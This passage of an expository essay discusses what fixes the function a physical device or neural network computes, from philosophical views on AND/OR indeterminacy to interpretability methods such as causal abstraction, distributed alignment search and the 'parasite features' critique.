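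What this network computes depends on what d'Avila Garcez and Odense call an encoding map, which assigns truth values to the network's states. They take an activation of 1 to mean "true", so C is true when A or B is true. If 0 means "true" instead, the network computes AND with the same weights, because C is true only when A and B are both true.

They also cite the three-range example as a case where grouping the states differently changes the function. The hidden unit can illustrate this too if we remove its constant and threshold, so that its activation is A + B, which can be 0, 1 or 2. The unit computes OR if we count both 1 and 2 as "on", and AND if we count only 2. In most trained networks, activations vary continuously, so there are many more places to divide "on" from "off".

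D'Avila Garcez and Odense conclude that an encoding map needs restrictions. Without them, a network that always settles into one state could encode any set of statements, much as Putnam's rock could implement any automaton without inputs. But under the obvious restrictions, the same device can still be read as computing either AND or OR, because the map that makes "on" true is as simple as the one that makes "off" true. We still need a reason to prefer one map.

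### The semantic view

On the semantic view, the reason is what the states represent. The philosopher Mark Sprevak puts the view as the claim that "computation essentially involves representational content", a definition that Shagrir quotes in *In defense of the semantic view of computation* (2018). Michael Rescorla has also given a version of the main argument for it, although he thinks that some computation involves no representation at all. Shagrir's version has four steps:

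1. A physical system may implement several automata at once.
2. When we classify systems by what they compute, we may count one of these automata in one context and another in a different context.
3. Something other than implementation must therefore determine which automaton counts.
4. That something is, at least in part, the content of the system's states.

Shagrir supports step 2 with the example of a sensor that implements two automata. Only one matters to its job in a visual system, and only the other matters when the sensor is moved to an auditory system. A second sensor does the same auditory job but implements only the automaton that matters there. Shagrir thinks we would say that both sensors compute the same thing in the auditory system, and would ignore the first sensor's extra automaton. This seems right. Similarly, a manufacturer who discovered that some of its AND gates could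 also serve as OR gates would not conclude that it had been selling two kinds of gate.

For step 4, Shagrir first rules out the sensor's internal properties, since these are the same in both places. Content, however, can determine how the outputs are grouped. If low and medium outputs both mean "apple" and a high output means "orange", low and medium are grouped together and the three-range device computes AND. If medium comes to mean "orange", like high, the device computes OR.

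For Shagrir, a change of content changes the computation only if it changes which states share the same content. If "apple" and "orange" were replaced by "green" and "red", low and medium would still share one content, and the computation would be the same. This view is a compromise between Tyler Burge's, that any difference in content can make a computational difference, and Frances Egan's, that content makes no computational difference.

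The compromise solves only half of the problem. If the voltages represent fruit, we can work out how to group them, but not whether "orange" is 1 or 0, and without that we cannot tell AND from OR. To settle that, the contents have to be truth values or numbers, or at least something like "there is an orange" and "there is no orange", which we naturally treat as true and false. Papayannopoulos and colleagues note that discussions of interpretative indeterminacy nearly always assume contents of this abstract kind.

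Critics also object more generally that philosophers do not agree on what gives a state its content, so appealing to content replaces one hard question with another. Some also hope to explain the mind in terms of computation, and that explanation would be circular if computation already involved meaning. Shagrir replies that the semantic view is compatible with a purely physical explanation of content. Given such an explanation, computation would be physical too, and content would still be part of what makes a computation the one it is. He accepts that there may be no fact about which function a device computes if its internal states have no content that could settle the question.

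### The mechanistic view

Mechanists hold that a device's parts and organisation are enough to fix which function it computes, without any appeal to meaning. Joe Dewhurst defends a particularly strict form of this view. He accepts that we cannot say whether the two-range gate is an AND gate or an OR gate until its voltages have content, but he denies that this is a choice between two computations. On his view, the gate has one computational identity, which consists of its physical digits, its processing parts and how they interact. AND and OR are logical descriptions of what a larger system can use the gate for.

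This position is attractive because it is odd to say that relabelling a gate changes what it computes when relabelling doesn't change anything the gate can do. Dewhurst can also distinguish gates that differ physically. For example, a gate whose output is high if at least one input is high has a high output when given one low and one high input, where the original gate has a low one. Anyone with a voltmeter can detect this difference without knowing what the voltages mean.

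The drawback is that Dewhurst identifies a computation with particular voltages. Fresco and Miłkowski give the example of two gates that behave in the same pattern, but one has a low range of 0.1 to 0.5 volts and the other 0.11 to 0.5. On Dewhurst's view, this tiny difference makes them computationally distinct. An electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one, which uses water pressure instead of voltage, would differ even more. The view also implies that an AND gate and an OR gate could compute the same thing, because they could be physically identical and just labelled differently by two engineers.

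Dewhurst concedes that his argument might imply that no two systems are ever computationally equivalent. He suggests that experts can decide which physical properties are relevant to a given explanation. A physicist who cares only about temperature, for example, can treat a bar of wood and a bar of metal as the same. Shagrir answers that the analogy works only if each device has several computational properties to choose from. If a device has only one, its full physical mechanism, then two devices either share it or have nothing computational in common. If it has several, including AND and OR, then Dewhurst has accepted step 2 of Shagrir's argument.

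#### Dropping the voltages

For other mechanists, what a device computes depends on its organisation but not on its particular voltages. Dimitri Coelho Mollo identifies a computation by its *functional profile*, which specifies which inputs a device treats alike and how it responds to each class. A gate that divides its inputs into 0–4 and 5–10 volts can then have the same profile as one that divides them into 0–5 and 6–10. Fresco and Miłkowski similarly count two devices as equivalent if they have the same number of digits, the same number of processing units, and the same relations between input and output digits. On these accounts, an electrical gate and a hydraulic gate can compute the same thing, as most engineers would say they do.

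This repair creates a new difficulty, because the voltages distinguished the AND-like gate from the OR-like one. In both gates, one digit is the output only when both inputs have it, and the other digit is the output in every other case. The first digit is high voltage in the AND-like gate and low voltage in the OR-like gate. Fresco and Miłkowski distinguish the gates by placing them in the same larger system, where "low" is the same digit for both. A hydraulic gate in another machine has no such connection, so we need a reason to pair high pressure with high voltage rather than low.

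*Computational Individuation* develops this difficulty into a more drastic objection. Swapping 0 and 1 throughout a system of AND, OR and NOT gates exchanges AND with OR and leaves NOT unchanged, so the system keeps the same overall structure. The argument is that if structure is all there is to a digit, then 0 and 1 must be the same digit, because they have the same structure. Binary computation would then have only one digit, which is absurd.

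The argument shows only that a structural account cannot determine which digit is 1. The swap preserves the structure only because it also exchanges AND with OR. Within a single AND-like gate, the two digits have different roles, because one low input is enough to make the output low but one high input isn't enough to make it high. Even two things with matching roles can be distinct, as identical twins are. Dewhurst and Coelho Mollo would reply that which digit is 1 isn't part of the computation anyway.

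Shagrir's complaint about the three-range device is harder to answer. Coelho Mollo holds that this device is never equivalent to an ordinary AND gate, since it has a third digit. He welcomes the result, because a device with three stable states can do more than a device with two. But suppose two devices both use AND to do the same sensing task, and only one has a third state, which plays no part in the task. The same explanation works for both, and Shagrir thinks it should count as computational. He adds that we can always find finer differences. If a device turned out to respond differently to 0–1 and 1.5–3 volts, then on Coelho Mollo's view it would compute something new.

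Activations in neural networks vary continuously, so two trained networks will almost never have exactly the same profile. If we identify what a network computes with its most detailed available profile, we can hardly ever say that two networks compute the same thing.

#### Looking outside the device

Gualtiero Piccinini accepts Shagrir's first three steps but rejects the fourth. He agrees that facts outside a device help determine which automaton counts, but thinks the device's causal connections to its immediate surroundings are enough. These surroundings might be the keyboard and display for an ordinary computer, and they extend only as far as the sensory receptors and muscle fibres for a nervous system.

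Suppose the three-range device controls a robotic arm, which moves when the output is high and stays still when it is medium or low. The arm gives us a reason to group medium with low, and so to say that the device computes AND, without mentioning what any voltage means. Shagrir replies that the arm may raise the same problem, because a medium output might turn out to produce a small movement. Whether the device computes AND or OR would then depend on whether we count a small movement as moving.

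Piccinini also replies that devices usually perform their *maximal* task, the one that uses all the differences among their inputs and outputs. The device would then compute a function with three digits rather than AND or OR. This is reasonable for a purpose-built gate, since nobody would build in a third state without wanting to use it, but it is less convincing as a general rule. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2024), in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, mention the arithmetic unit of a computer's processor, which has more inputs than most of its operations need. They also point out that evolution doesn't guarantee an efficient design.

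### The function a device serves

Fresco, Artiga and Wolf look further outside the device than Piccinini does, but like him they don't appeal to content. They rely on *teleological functions*, which are effects that help explain why a part exists. Hearts pump blood and make thumping noises, but only the pumping helps explain why animals have hearts. A part may have several such functions, some more remote than others. A heart pumps blood by contracting, and delivers oxygen by pumping blood. In their view, we should first try to determine which computation a device performs by looking at the device itself, then at its immediate surroundings, and turn to remote functions only if the nearer ones don't settle the question.

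They illustrate this with an imaginary kind of plankton that has two light receptors, each of which can register no light, dim light or bright light. The plankton swims upwards if both receptors register bright light, drifts if neither registers any light, and otherwise swims sideways. This is the three-range device again, with light as the input and movement as the output.

In one setting, swimming upwards helps the plankton find food near the surface. It swims upwards only when both receptors register bright light, so the visual system computes AND. In another setting, the plankton benefits from moving either sideways or upwards, because both get it away from competitors. Any light produces one of these movements, so the same system computes OR.

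This kind of account can explain mistakes. If the plankton swims upwards in the dark, its visual system has *miscomputed*, because it has failed to do what it is there to do. A purely physical description would show only that the system sometimes behaves this way.

Fresco, Artiga and Wolf say, however, that when the plankton is looking for food, its sideways movements are part of a random search. Searching also helps an animal find food, so sideways movement seems to have a function of its own, and it isn't clear why we should group it with drifting. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf also assume that the plankton's movements divide naturally into kinds. Shagrir doubts that such assumptions can be avoided, because we can group the wider effects of a device in different ways, just as we can group its voltages. For example, if a large arm movement reached apples and a medium one reached only small apples,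 we would again have to decide whether small apples count.

Another objection is that appealing to remote functions just renames the semantic view, since one popular theory explains content in terms of biological function. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf reply that function alone isn't enough for content. Hearts and wings have functions but don't represent anything, and most theories of representation add a further requirement, such as a part that sends a signal and another that uses it.

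Shagrir replies with a case in which content and function conflict. The three-range device sorts fruit. A low output means "apple", and a medium or high output means "orange", but the arm moves only when the output is high. The device's effect on the arm therefore favours AND, while its contents favour OR. The AND description is useless for explaining how the device sorts apples from oranges, because it groups some of the oranges with the apples, but it is the one we need to explain when the arm moves. Shagrir takes the case to show that content at least sometimes determines the computation. The case also suggests that which computation we attribute to the device depends on what we are trying to explain, and a defender of functions could accept that.

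History also matters on this account. Suppose some of the plankton migrate to a place where the rest of the animal no longer uses the visual system's output. According to Fresco, Artiga and Wolf, the visual system then stops computing, although nothing in it has changed. And if a new part that uses the OR pattern appeared in a plankton by accident, the visual system would not yet have the function of computing OR, even though a physical duplicate with a normal history would. They accept both of these strange conclusions. Anyone who applied the account to a neural network would need something to take the place of evolution, and training is the obvious candidate.

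### Egan's view of content as a gloss

Frances Egan thinks content plays no part in determining which function a device computes. She calls content a *gloss*, a way of describing a device in terms of what its states are about. Causal facts may support such a description, but the description doesn't explain what the device does. Shagrir objected that if content helps to determine the computation, and content is a gloss, then the computation must be partly a gloss too. Egan answers him in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*.

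Their example is a device that connects two touch sensors to an arm and has the same internal organisation in two scenarios. In the first, pressing a sensor sends a high voltage (5 to 10 volts) to the device, and the arm moves if at least one sensor is pressed. In the second, pressing a sensor sends a low voltage (below 5 volts), and the arm moves only if both sensors are pressed. Shagrir describes the device as an OR gate in the first scenario and an AND gate in the second.

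A single physical gate can compute both OR and AND. Its output is high if either input is high, and low if both are low. If high voltage represents pressure, a high output means there is pressure on the left or the right. If low voltage represents pressure, a low output means there is pressure on the left *and* the right. Shagrir concludes that what the voltages represent determines which function the device computes.

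Egan agrees about the behaviour but not about what explains it. How the device responds to a given voltage depends on its internal causal organisation. Which voltage it receives when somebody presses a sensor depends on causal facts outside the device, not on facts about what represents what. She argues that once we have said how the device behaves under each set of voltages, nothing about its computational description remains indeterminate. We may say that a high voltage represents pressure if we find it helpful, but this adds nothing to the explanation.

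Egan is right that the wiring alone explains when the arm moves. An engineer could predict every movement without using the word "represents". But we don't have to describe the wiring with the word "OR". In the first scenario, we can say that the arm moves if there is pressure on the left or the right. We can also say that it stays still if there is no pressure on the left *and* none on the right. Both descriptions fit the same facts, and we choose "OR" because we treat pressure and movement as the 1s.

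Egan could reply that a choice between two ways of reporting the same facts is what she means by a gloss. Her position would then be close to Dewhurst's, on which a single causal pattern has more than one logical description. She would also have to answer Shagrir's question about equivalence. If the computation is just the full pattern of responses, two devices that use AND for the same task compute different things whenever one has a state that the other lacks.

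### What this means for a claim that a circuit computes AND

A *circuit* is a part of a neural network that researchers hold responsible for some behaviour. Suppose a researcher finds a circuit that is active only when a text is in French and contains a question, and says that it computes AND. The researcher is assuming that activity means "yes". If activity meant "no", the circuit would compute OR, since it is *inactive* whenever the text is not in French or contains no question. No experiment could favour one of these descriptions, because both imply the same activity for every text. The researcher only has to state which labels they are using and keep to them.

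Grouping activations raises a more serious problem. Suppose the circuit is weakly active when the text meets only one of the two conditions. The circuit computes AND if the researcher counts weak activity as "off", and OR if the researcher counts it as "on". A graph of the circuit's activity does not show where to draw the line. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf argue that in such cases a computational explanation must also give a reason for choosing one function over its rivals. Saying only that the circuit computes "either AND or OR" would be safe, but it is less informative and may end the investigation too early.

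Their best example is a neurone in locusts that responds to approaching objects and helps the locust escape. Fabrizio Gabbiani and his colleagues asked whether it adds or multiplies two signals, one related to the object's size and the other to its speed. Simple addition did not fit the neurone's firing rates. They found evidence that the neurone compresses at least one of the signals roughly logarithmically, adds the results, and then applies something close to an exponential to the sum. Adding the logarithms of two numbers and taking the exponential of the sum gives their product, so the neurone as a whole multiplies.

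The signals are only summed where they meet. That sum is part of a multiplication because of what happens before and after it. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf add that the sum remains indeterminate, since another part of the locust's visual system could in principle use it as plain addition. They don't regard this as a defect, and speculate that a brain with limited resources might use one structure for several purposes.

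A researcher can look for the same kind of evidence in a neural network by changing the circuit's activity and watching the parts that receive it. If those parts respond the same way when weak activity is removed, but differently when it is made strong, they treat weak activity as "off", and there is good reason to say that the circuit computes AND. The result may differ between receiving parts. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf consider a version of their plankton in which one part uses the AND pattern in the visual system's output and another uses the OR pattern. They conclude that the system can compute both functions at once. If a network contains a circuit like this, the circuit computes AND only relative to some of the parts that use its output, and the researcher needs to say which.

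## Implementation as causal abstraction in neural networks

Geiger and colleagues base their account of implementation on experiments in which a researcher changes one part of a network and observes the effects on other parts. Like Chalmers, they require an implementing system to share the causal structure of the computation, but they drop his rule about separate regions. They also allow a researcher to re-describe the network and look for the algorithm in the new description. On their account, a network implements an algorithm when the algorithm correctly simplifies some permitted re-description of the network, including the effects of interventions.

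### Algorithms and networks as causal models

A *causal model* M = (V, F) consists of a set of variables V and a set of rules F. For each variable X, F contains one rule, or *mechanism*, F_X, which gives the value of X from the values of other variables. If no variable depends on itself, even indirectly, we can run the model by setting its inputs and working forwards. Run(M) is the complete list of resulting values.

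The three-step matching algorithm can be written as a causal model with seven variables. Its inputs A₁, A₂, A₃ and A₄ are each 0 or 1, so there are only two kinds of object. B₁ is the XNOR of A₁ and A₂, B₂ is the XNOR of A₃ and A₄, and C is the XNOR of B₁ and B₂. XNOR is 1 if its two inputs are the same and 0 otherwise. A neural network is also a causal model. Its variables are its units, and its mechanisms are determined by its weights and activation functions.

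A *hard intervention* replaces a variable's mechanism with a fixed value. If we fix B₂ at 1, it no longer depends on A₃ or A₄, and the answer depends only on whether the first pair matches. We write Mᵢ for the model M after an intervention i. Geiger and colleagues also use a much broader notion, the *interventional*, for any operation that turns one model into another with the same variables. For example, an interventional could change B₂ from XNOR to AND, or make it depend on all four inputs.

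Some interventionals change so much of a model that they no longer isolate any part of it. *Causal Abstraction* therefore allows only sets of interventionals that obey the same two laws as hard interventions. Operations on different variables must give the same result in either order, and a second operation on the same variable must override the first. Setting individual digits of a number obeys both laws. Setting the tens digit to 4 doesn't affect the units digit, and setting the tens digit to 7 afterwards replaces the 4. Flipping a variable between 0 and 1 breaks the second law, because two flips restore the original value, whereas the second flip alone would have changed it.

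### Two routes to the same result

Let L be a detailed model, such as a network, and H a simpler one, such as an algorithm. An *exact transformation* connects them with two maps. The map τ turns values of L's variables into values of H's variables, and ω turns interventions on L into interventions on H. We can then intervene on L, run it and translate the result, or we can translate the intervention first and run H. The two routes must agree for every intervention i that ω covers:

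τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

This equation covers what would happen under interventions as well as what actually happens, so it includes the kind of counterfactual condition that Putnam's rock fails to meet.

A *constructive abstraction* is an exact transformation that comes from grouping variables. Each variable X in H has its own group of variables in L, written Π_X, and a map π_X from the joint values of the group to the values of X. The groups cannot overlap, but some variables in L may belong to none of them. *Causal Abstraction* proves that any constructive abstraction amounts to ignoring some variables, merging others into single variables, and merging values. For example, an engineer merges values by counting every voltage near 4 as a 1.

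### The matching network worked by hand

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition with a network that has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer contains two copies of the equality detector that works by subtraction:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

At most one unit in each pair is above zero, so h₁ + h₂ is the distance |x₁ − x₂|, which we can call p, and h₃ + h₄ is |x₃ − x₄|, or q. The second hidden layer computes ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q. The first two of these add up to |p − q|. With output weights of 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, the output is

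y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q).

An output of zero means True, and anything above zero means False. One online copy of the paper gives the last two weights as +0.99, but the four possible cases for binary inputs show that they must be negative.

| First pair | Second pair | p | q | y with −0.99 | y with +0.99 | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| match | match | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | True |
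| match | differ | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.99 | False |
| differ | match | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 1.99 | False |
| differ | differ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.98 | True |

With +0.99, the network would answer False when both pairs differ. *Causal Abstraction* has a larger version of the network, and its formula for the output also subtracts these terms. A weight of exactly −1 wouldn't work either, because y would be zero in every row. Even −0.99 works only for a limited range of inputs. If p is 200 and q is 1, y is 0.01 and the network wrongly answers False.

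To show that the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of this network, we pair B₁ with the group {h₁, h₂}, B₂ with {h₃, h₄}, and C with y. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the algorithm. B₁ counts as 1 when h₁ = h₂, B₂ counts as 1 when h₃ = h₄, and C counts as 1 when y is zero.

We can test the pairing with an *interchange intervention*, which replaces part of a network's internal state on one input, the *base*, with the value that part has on another, the *source*. Let the base be (0, 1, 1, 1), where only the second pair matches, and the source (0, 0, 1, 0), where only the first pair matches. We run the network on the source, record h₃ and h₄, and put these values into the run on the base. In the algorithm, we do the same with B₂.

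| Run | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | y | Network's answer | B₁, B₂ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.01 | False | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Source | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | False | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Base, with the second comparison from the source | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | True | 0, 0 | 1 |

The network and the algorithm both switch to True. Neither input produced that answer by itself, so the swap can't have just copied the source's answer. The later units depend on the first hidden layer only through p and q, so every swap between binary inputs leads to one of the four cases in the earlier table. The network is right in all four, so we don't have to try the other swaps one by one.

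The pairing fails for some states that no input can produce. Suppose we set h₁ and h₂ to 5 by hand while the second pair matches. The two units are equal, so this would be a match under the rule for B₁, and the algorithm would return True. But p is now 10, y is 0.1, and the network returns False. The definition avoids the problem by letting the maps be partial, so that they don't apply to such states. A constructive abstraction therefore describes only what happens when we move a network among states that it reaches on some input.

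### Re-describing a network

Training rarely produces such tidy groups of units. Researchers could not find the algorithm in a trained matching network by grouping units, but they found it after rotating the activation space of a hidden layer.

A rotation is one kind of *translation*, which re-describes a system in new variables without losing information. Formally, a translation is a one-to-one map τ from the values of the old variables to those of the new ones. To run the translated model τ(L), we convert the new values back into old ones, apply the original mechanisms and convert the results into new values.

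*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* gives the example of a small network that computes AND. It rotates its two inputs by 20 degrees to get h₁ and h₂, and outputs True if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above zero. The input (0, 1) gives hidden values of about −0.34 and 0.94, and (1, 1) gives 0.60 and 1.28. If h₁ carried the first input, copying h₁ from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1) would change the output to True. But the total is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network still outputs False, because each input is spread over both hidden units. Rotating the axes back by 20 degrees gives new coordinates that are just the original inputs. Copying the first of these coordinates instead gives (1, 1), so the hidden values become 0.60 and 1.28 and the network outputs True.

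Geiger and colleagues combine the two operations. H is an *abstraction under translation* of L if H is a constructive abstraction of some translation τ(L). Under their principle, "No Computation without Abstraction", a system implements a computation only if the two stand in this relation. This condition is necessary but not claimed to be sufficient, so it is compatible with the semantic view. The principle does not specify which translations are permitted, and the account depends heavily on that choice.

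### A circuit with an idle comparison

Geiger and colleagues show why with a second circuit, M*, which has the same four inputs as the matching algorithm. Its variable D₁ compares the first pair, as B₁ does, but nothing in the circuit uses D₁. D₂ computes the whole answer directly from all four inputs, and C copies D₂.

M* has no variable for the second comparison, but we can define one. D₂ is 1 exactly when the two comparisons agree, so XNOR(D₁, D₂) is 1 exactly when the second pair matches. Renaming D₁ as B₁ and replacing D₂ with B₂ = XNOR(D₁, D₂) loses no information and turns M* into the matching algorithm. The algorithm is therefore an abstraction under translation of M*.

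The oddness shows up when we intervene. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), only the first pair matches, so D₁ is 1, while D₂ and C are 0. In the matching algorithm, changing B₁ to 0 makes both comparisons 0 and the answer 1. In M*, changing D₁ to 0 doesn't affect the answer. To get the same effect, we also have to give D₂ a new mechanism that ignores the first pair and gives 1 when A₃ and A₄ differ. To reproduce the effect of setting B₁ to 1, we have to give D₂ a different mechanism, which gives 1 when A₃ and A₄ are the same. Each intervention thus adds a separate comparison of the second pair that wasn't in M*.

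Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that M* implements the matching algorithm, though many people would disagree, especially since D₂ could be a lookup table with 16 rows. They argue that if we want to explain one fixed pattern of inputs and outputs, the translation already gives us complete control over the system in the algorithm's terms, and it is hard to see what more a causal explanation could offer. They trace the intuition against M* to a further demand, that a good explanation should help us predict new cases. A child who uses the three steps to solve the task with shapes and faces should also be able to solve it with shapes and arrows, as long as she can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, but we couldn't expect this of a lookup table.

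This defence keeps the definition simple, but it means that "the network implements the algorithm" can be true even when we learn very little from it. We also can't reject M* just by saying that D₁ and D₂ are its real variables. Translations are reversible, so the matching algorithm also implements M* on this account. Anyone who wants to treat the two differently has to explain why some variables are more basic than others, or restrict the permitted translations.

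### Distributed alignment search

For a large network, nobody can work out a useful translation by hand. *Distributed alignment search*, the method that *Finding Alignments* introduced, learns one by gradient descent. The researcher chooses an algorithm, one of its variables, a layer of the network, and the number of dimensions, k, that the variable may occupy. The search then repeats these steps:

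1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and record the layer's activations for each.
2. Multiply both lists of activations by a rotation matrix R.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base activations with those of the source.
4. Rotate the result back with R⁻¹ and let the network finish its run.
5. Compare the network's output with the algorithm's output after the matching swap, and adjust R to bring the two closer together.

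The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. The training loss adds up the disagreement in step 5 over many pairs of inputs:

loss(R) = Σ d(network's output after the swap, algorithm's output after the swap)

The usual choice for d is cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives a low probability to the algorithm's answer. After training, the researcher scores the map on new pairs by *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. If the base and source are always the same input, IIA is ordinary accuracy.

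An IIA score needs a baseline. Suppose that pairs in the matching task match half the time and that a swap has no effect on the network. The network still scores 50 per cent, because half of the swaps wouldn't have changed the algorithm's answer.

*Finding Alignments* reports an IIA of 100 per cent for a network trained on the matching task, and the same score for a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another when the two differed in a single word. The algorithm for the language model had a variable for the relation between the two differing words, such as "dog" implying "mammal". But the researchers could split the state they found for this variable into two parts, one for each word. The state appeared to be a record of the words, from which later layers could work out the relation. The researchers could not split the matching network's states in this way, and concluded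 that that network had computed the comparisons themselves. The language model's record of the words is like the memory in Chalmers's argument, and IIA alone doesn't distinguish it from a variable for the relation.

IIA is also a weaker test than the definition of abstraction, because it compares only final outputs. If an algorithm had an idle variable like D₁, we could pair it with any part of the network that doesn't affect the output and still score 100 per cent. Causal scrubbing, a related method, replaces activations only in ways that a hypothesis implies should not matter, and checks whether the network still performs as well.

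Researchers still use distributed alignment search on large models. For example, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses it to study how Llama, a Meta language model, reasons about cyclic concepts, and looks for each variable in a low-dimensional subspace.

### Why researchers choose linear maps

A rotation is a linear map, meaning that each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. Researchers favor linear maps partly because the maps can't do much computing themselves. No weighted sum of two binary digits gives their XNOR, so a rule that permits only linear maps excludes the re-description that turned M* into the matching algorithm. Some limit on the maps is necessary, since unrestricted maps make claims of implementation trivial. Linear maps also suit the way networks work, because each layer can easily use whatever a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations can recover.

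There is some evidence that variables found in this way help with prediction. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues, who located variables using only linear maps and then predicted how a model would behave on variants of a task. For example, the task might be to check whether a price lies between two numbers, and the variants might give the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

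The main reason for the choice, however, is the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that networks encode concepts as directions or linear subspaces of their activations. In the version that McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) state in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, each concept has its own vector, or list of numbers, and the network's state is the sum of the vectors for the concepts present. If "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], then "dogs jump" is [2.6, 1.5].

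Researchers have used linear methods to find variables for arithmetic, sentiment, grammar, factual recall and the truth of statements. This is good evidence that many variables have roughly linear encodings. It is weaker evidence that all of them do, because a search that permits only linear maps can't find other kinds of encoding. Researchers can also miss a linear encoding that exists. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on moves in the board game Othello and found what looked like a non-linear encoding of the board. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found a linear one by labelling each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of black or white.

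Róbert Csordás and colleagues found a clear exception to the linear representation hypothesis in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. They trained the networks to repeat lists of symbols. In some of these networks, a vector's direction indicates the symbol and its order of magnitude indicates the symbol's position in the list. If a symbol occurs twice, the vectors for both occurrences lie along the same line, so no linear subspace holds one position alone. Geiger and colleagues, however, knew of no causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a large pretrained language model. Joshua Engels and colleagues found features in such models that need more than one dimension, but these features still occupy linear subspaces, so they count only against the narrower hypothesis that every concept is a single direction.

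#### Word order

The simple sum would give "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same vector. McCoy and colleagues test an older proposal that avoids this problem, the tensor product representation. It gives one vector f to each word and another vector r to each position, such as subject or object, and multiplies every number in f by every number in r. The network's state is then W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b, where ⊗ is this multiplication, and W and b reshape the total into a single list of numbers.

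They fitted this formula to the internal states of seven large language models, and it approximated them closely. In some experiments they replaced a network's whole process for producing a representation with the formula, and the network's behaviour hardly changed. They could also edit a state by moving "clever" from one position to another. A model given "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" then behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. The formula also worked for combinations left out of the fitting, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence, which suggests that the models don't store a separate concept for every pairing of word and position.

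These results support the use of linear maps more than the simple form of the hypothesis. "Cats" has no single direction, because its vector as a subject differs from its vector as an object. But if the position vectors are linearly independent, a linear operation can still recover which word is the subject. A rotation could therefore isolate a variable for "the subject", though not a fixed direction for "cats".

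#### How linear encodings arise in training

*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) treats linearity as a matter of degree. Suppose a network sees squares and circles that are either red or blue. We can subtract the average activations for red circles from those for red squares, then do the same for the blue shapes. If the network encodes shape linearly, the two differences point in the same direction and their cosine similarity, α, is 1. When the differences are at right angles, α is 0.

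For a simple network without activation functions, Yang and colleagues derive the value that α reaches at the end of training:

α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y))

Here νₓ measures how much the inputs vary with particular combinations of shape and colour, relative to how much they vary with shape alone, and ν_y measures the same thing for the target outputs. If both are 1/4, α is 0.6, but α is 1 if either is zero, as in ordinary classifiers with separate labels for shape and colour. Earlier theories had also predicted perfect linearity for these classifiers.

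Real networks usually fall short of that. Yang and colleagues trained an image network on pictures of three-dimensional shapes, and its α rose and fell during training before levelling off well below 1. Their theory implies that depth makes encodings more linear and that activation functions such as ReLU make them less linear. They found evidence for the second effect in the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4, where linear structure was stronger just before the activation function than just after it.

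If α is 0.6, a single direction can only be a compromise between the directions for red and blue shapes. So if IIA with a rotation is imperfect, the algorithm may be slightly wrong, or it may be right and the network's encoding not quite linear.

### Linear maps that join unrelated directions

A high score can also be misleading. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that a linear map can create the appearance of a variable by combining two directions that are unrelated in the network's normal operation, one that separates the inputs and one that changes the output. They call the result a *parasite feature*.

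They begin with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, and add a unit that records whether the subject is male or female. This unit doesn't pass its activation to any other unit, so it can't affect anything. Suppose its activation is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and that the model produces a plural verb when its activation along a second direction is above zero. Both subjects are singular and have an activation of −0.5 along that direction, so their states are (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5). Now suppose we take the run on "man" and replace only the component along the diagonal between the two axes with its value for "woman". This adds 1 to both coordinates, giving (0, 0.5), and the model produces a plural verb. The swap makes it look as if the model uses the subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are", although gender has no effect on the verb when the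 model runs normally.

The diagonal is a rotated axis, so the problem also arises with rotations. Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable invertible linear map exists whenever two conditions hold. The inputs must form two sufficiently tight and well-separated groups along one direction, and another direction must reliably steer the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

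They then looked for the effect in real models. In Pythia-1B, a small language model, rotations linked the subject's gender to the verb's number only weakly, but a slightly richer kind of map, a rotation followed by an arbitrary invertible linear map on just two coordinates, linked them strongly. Nobody would propose this link as a real part of the model, so the result is not much of a problem by itself.

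Sutter and colleagues also studied Llama-3.1-8B, which adds two-digit numbers with over 99 per cent accuracy. A benchmark for interpretability methods had suggested that it might use a variable for carrying the one. For example, 27 + 64 carries a one and 18 + 11 doesn't, so swapping the variable from the second sum into the first should change 91 to 81. Rotations failed to find such a variable. The richer maps succeeded, but two further results cast doubt on whether they had found a real carry variable. Removing the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at about 99.1 per cent. Sutter and colleagues could also use the direction that separates carrying from non-carrying sums to change answers by amounts other than ten, which a real carry would never do.

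Whether a feature is a parasite depends on whether the two directions are causally independent, a term Sutter and colleagues admit they use informally. Their removal test isn't conclusive either, since networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Still, removing a subspace helps to show whether the network needs it to get the answer right, which IIA doesn't test. Interchange interventions show only that the subspace can control the answer.

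## Whether any network can be matched to any algorithm
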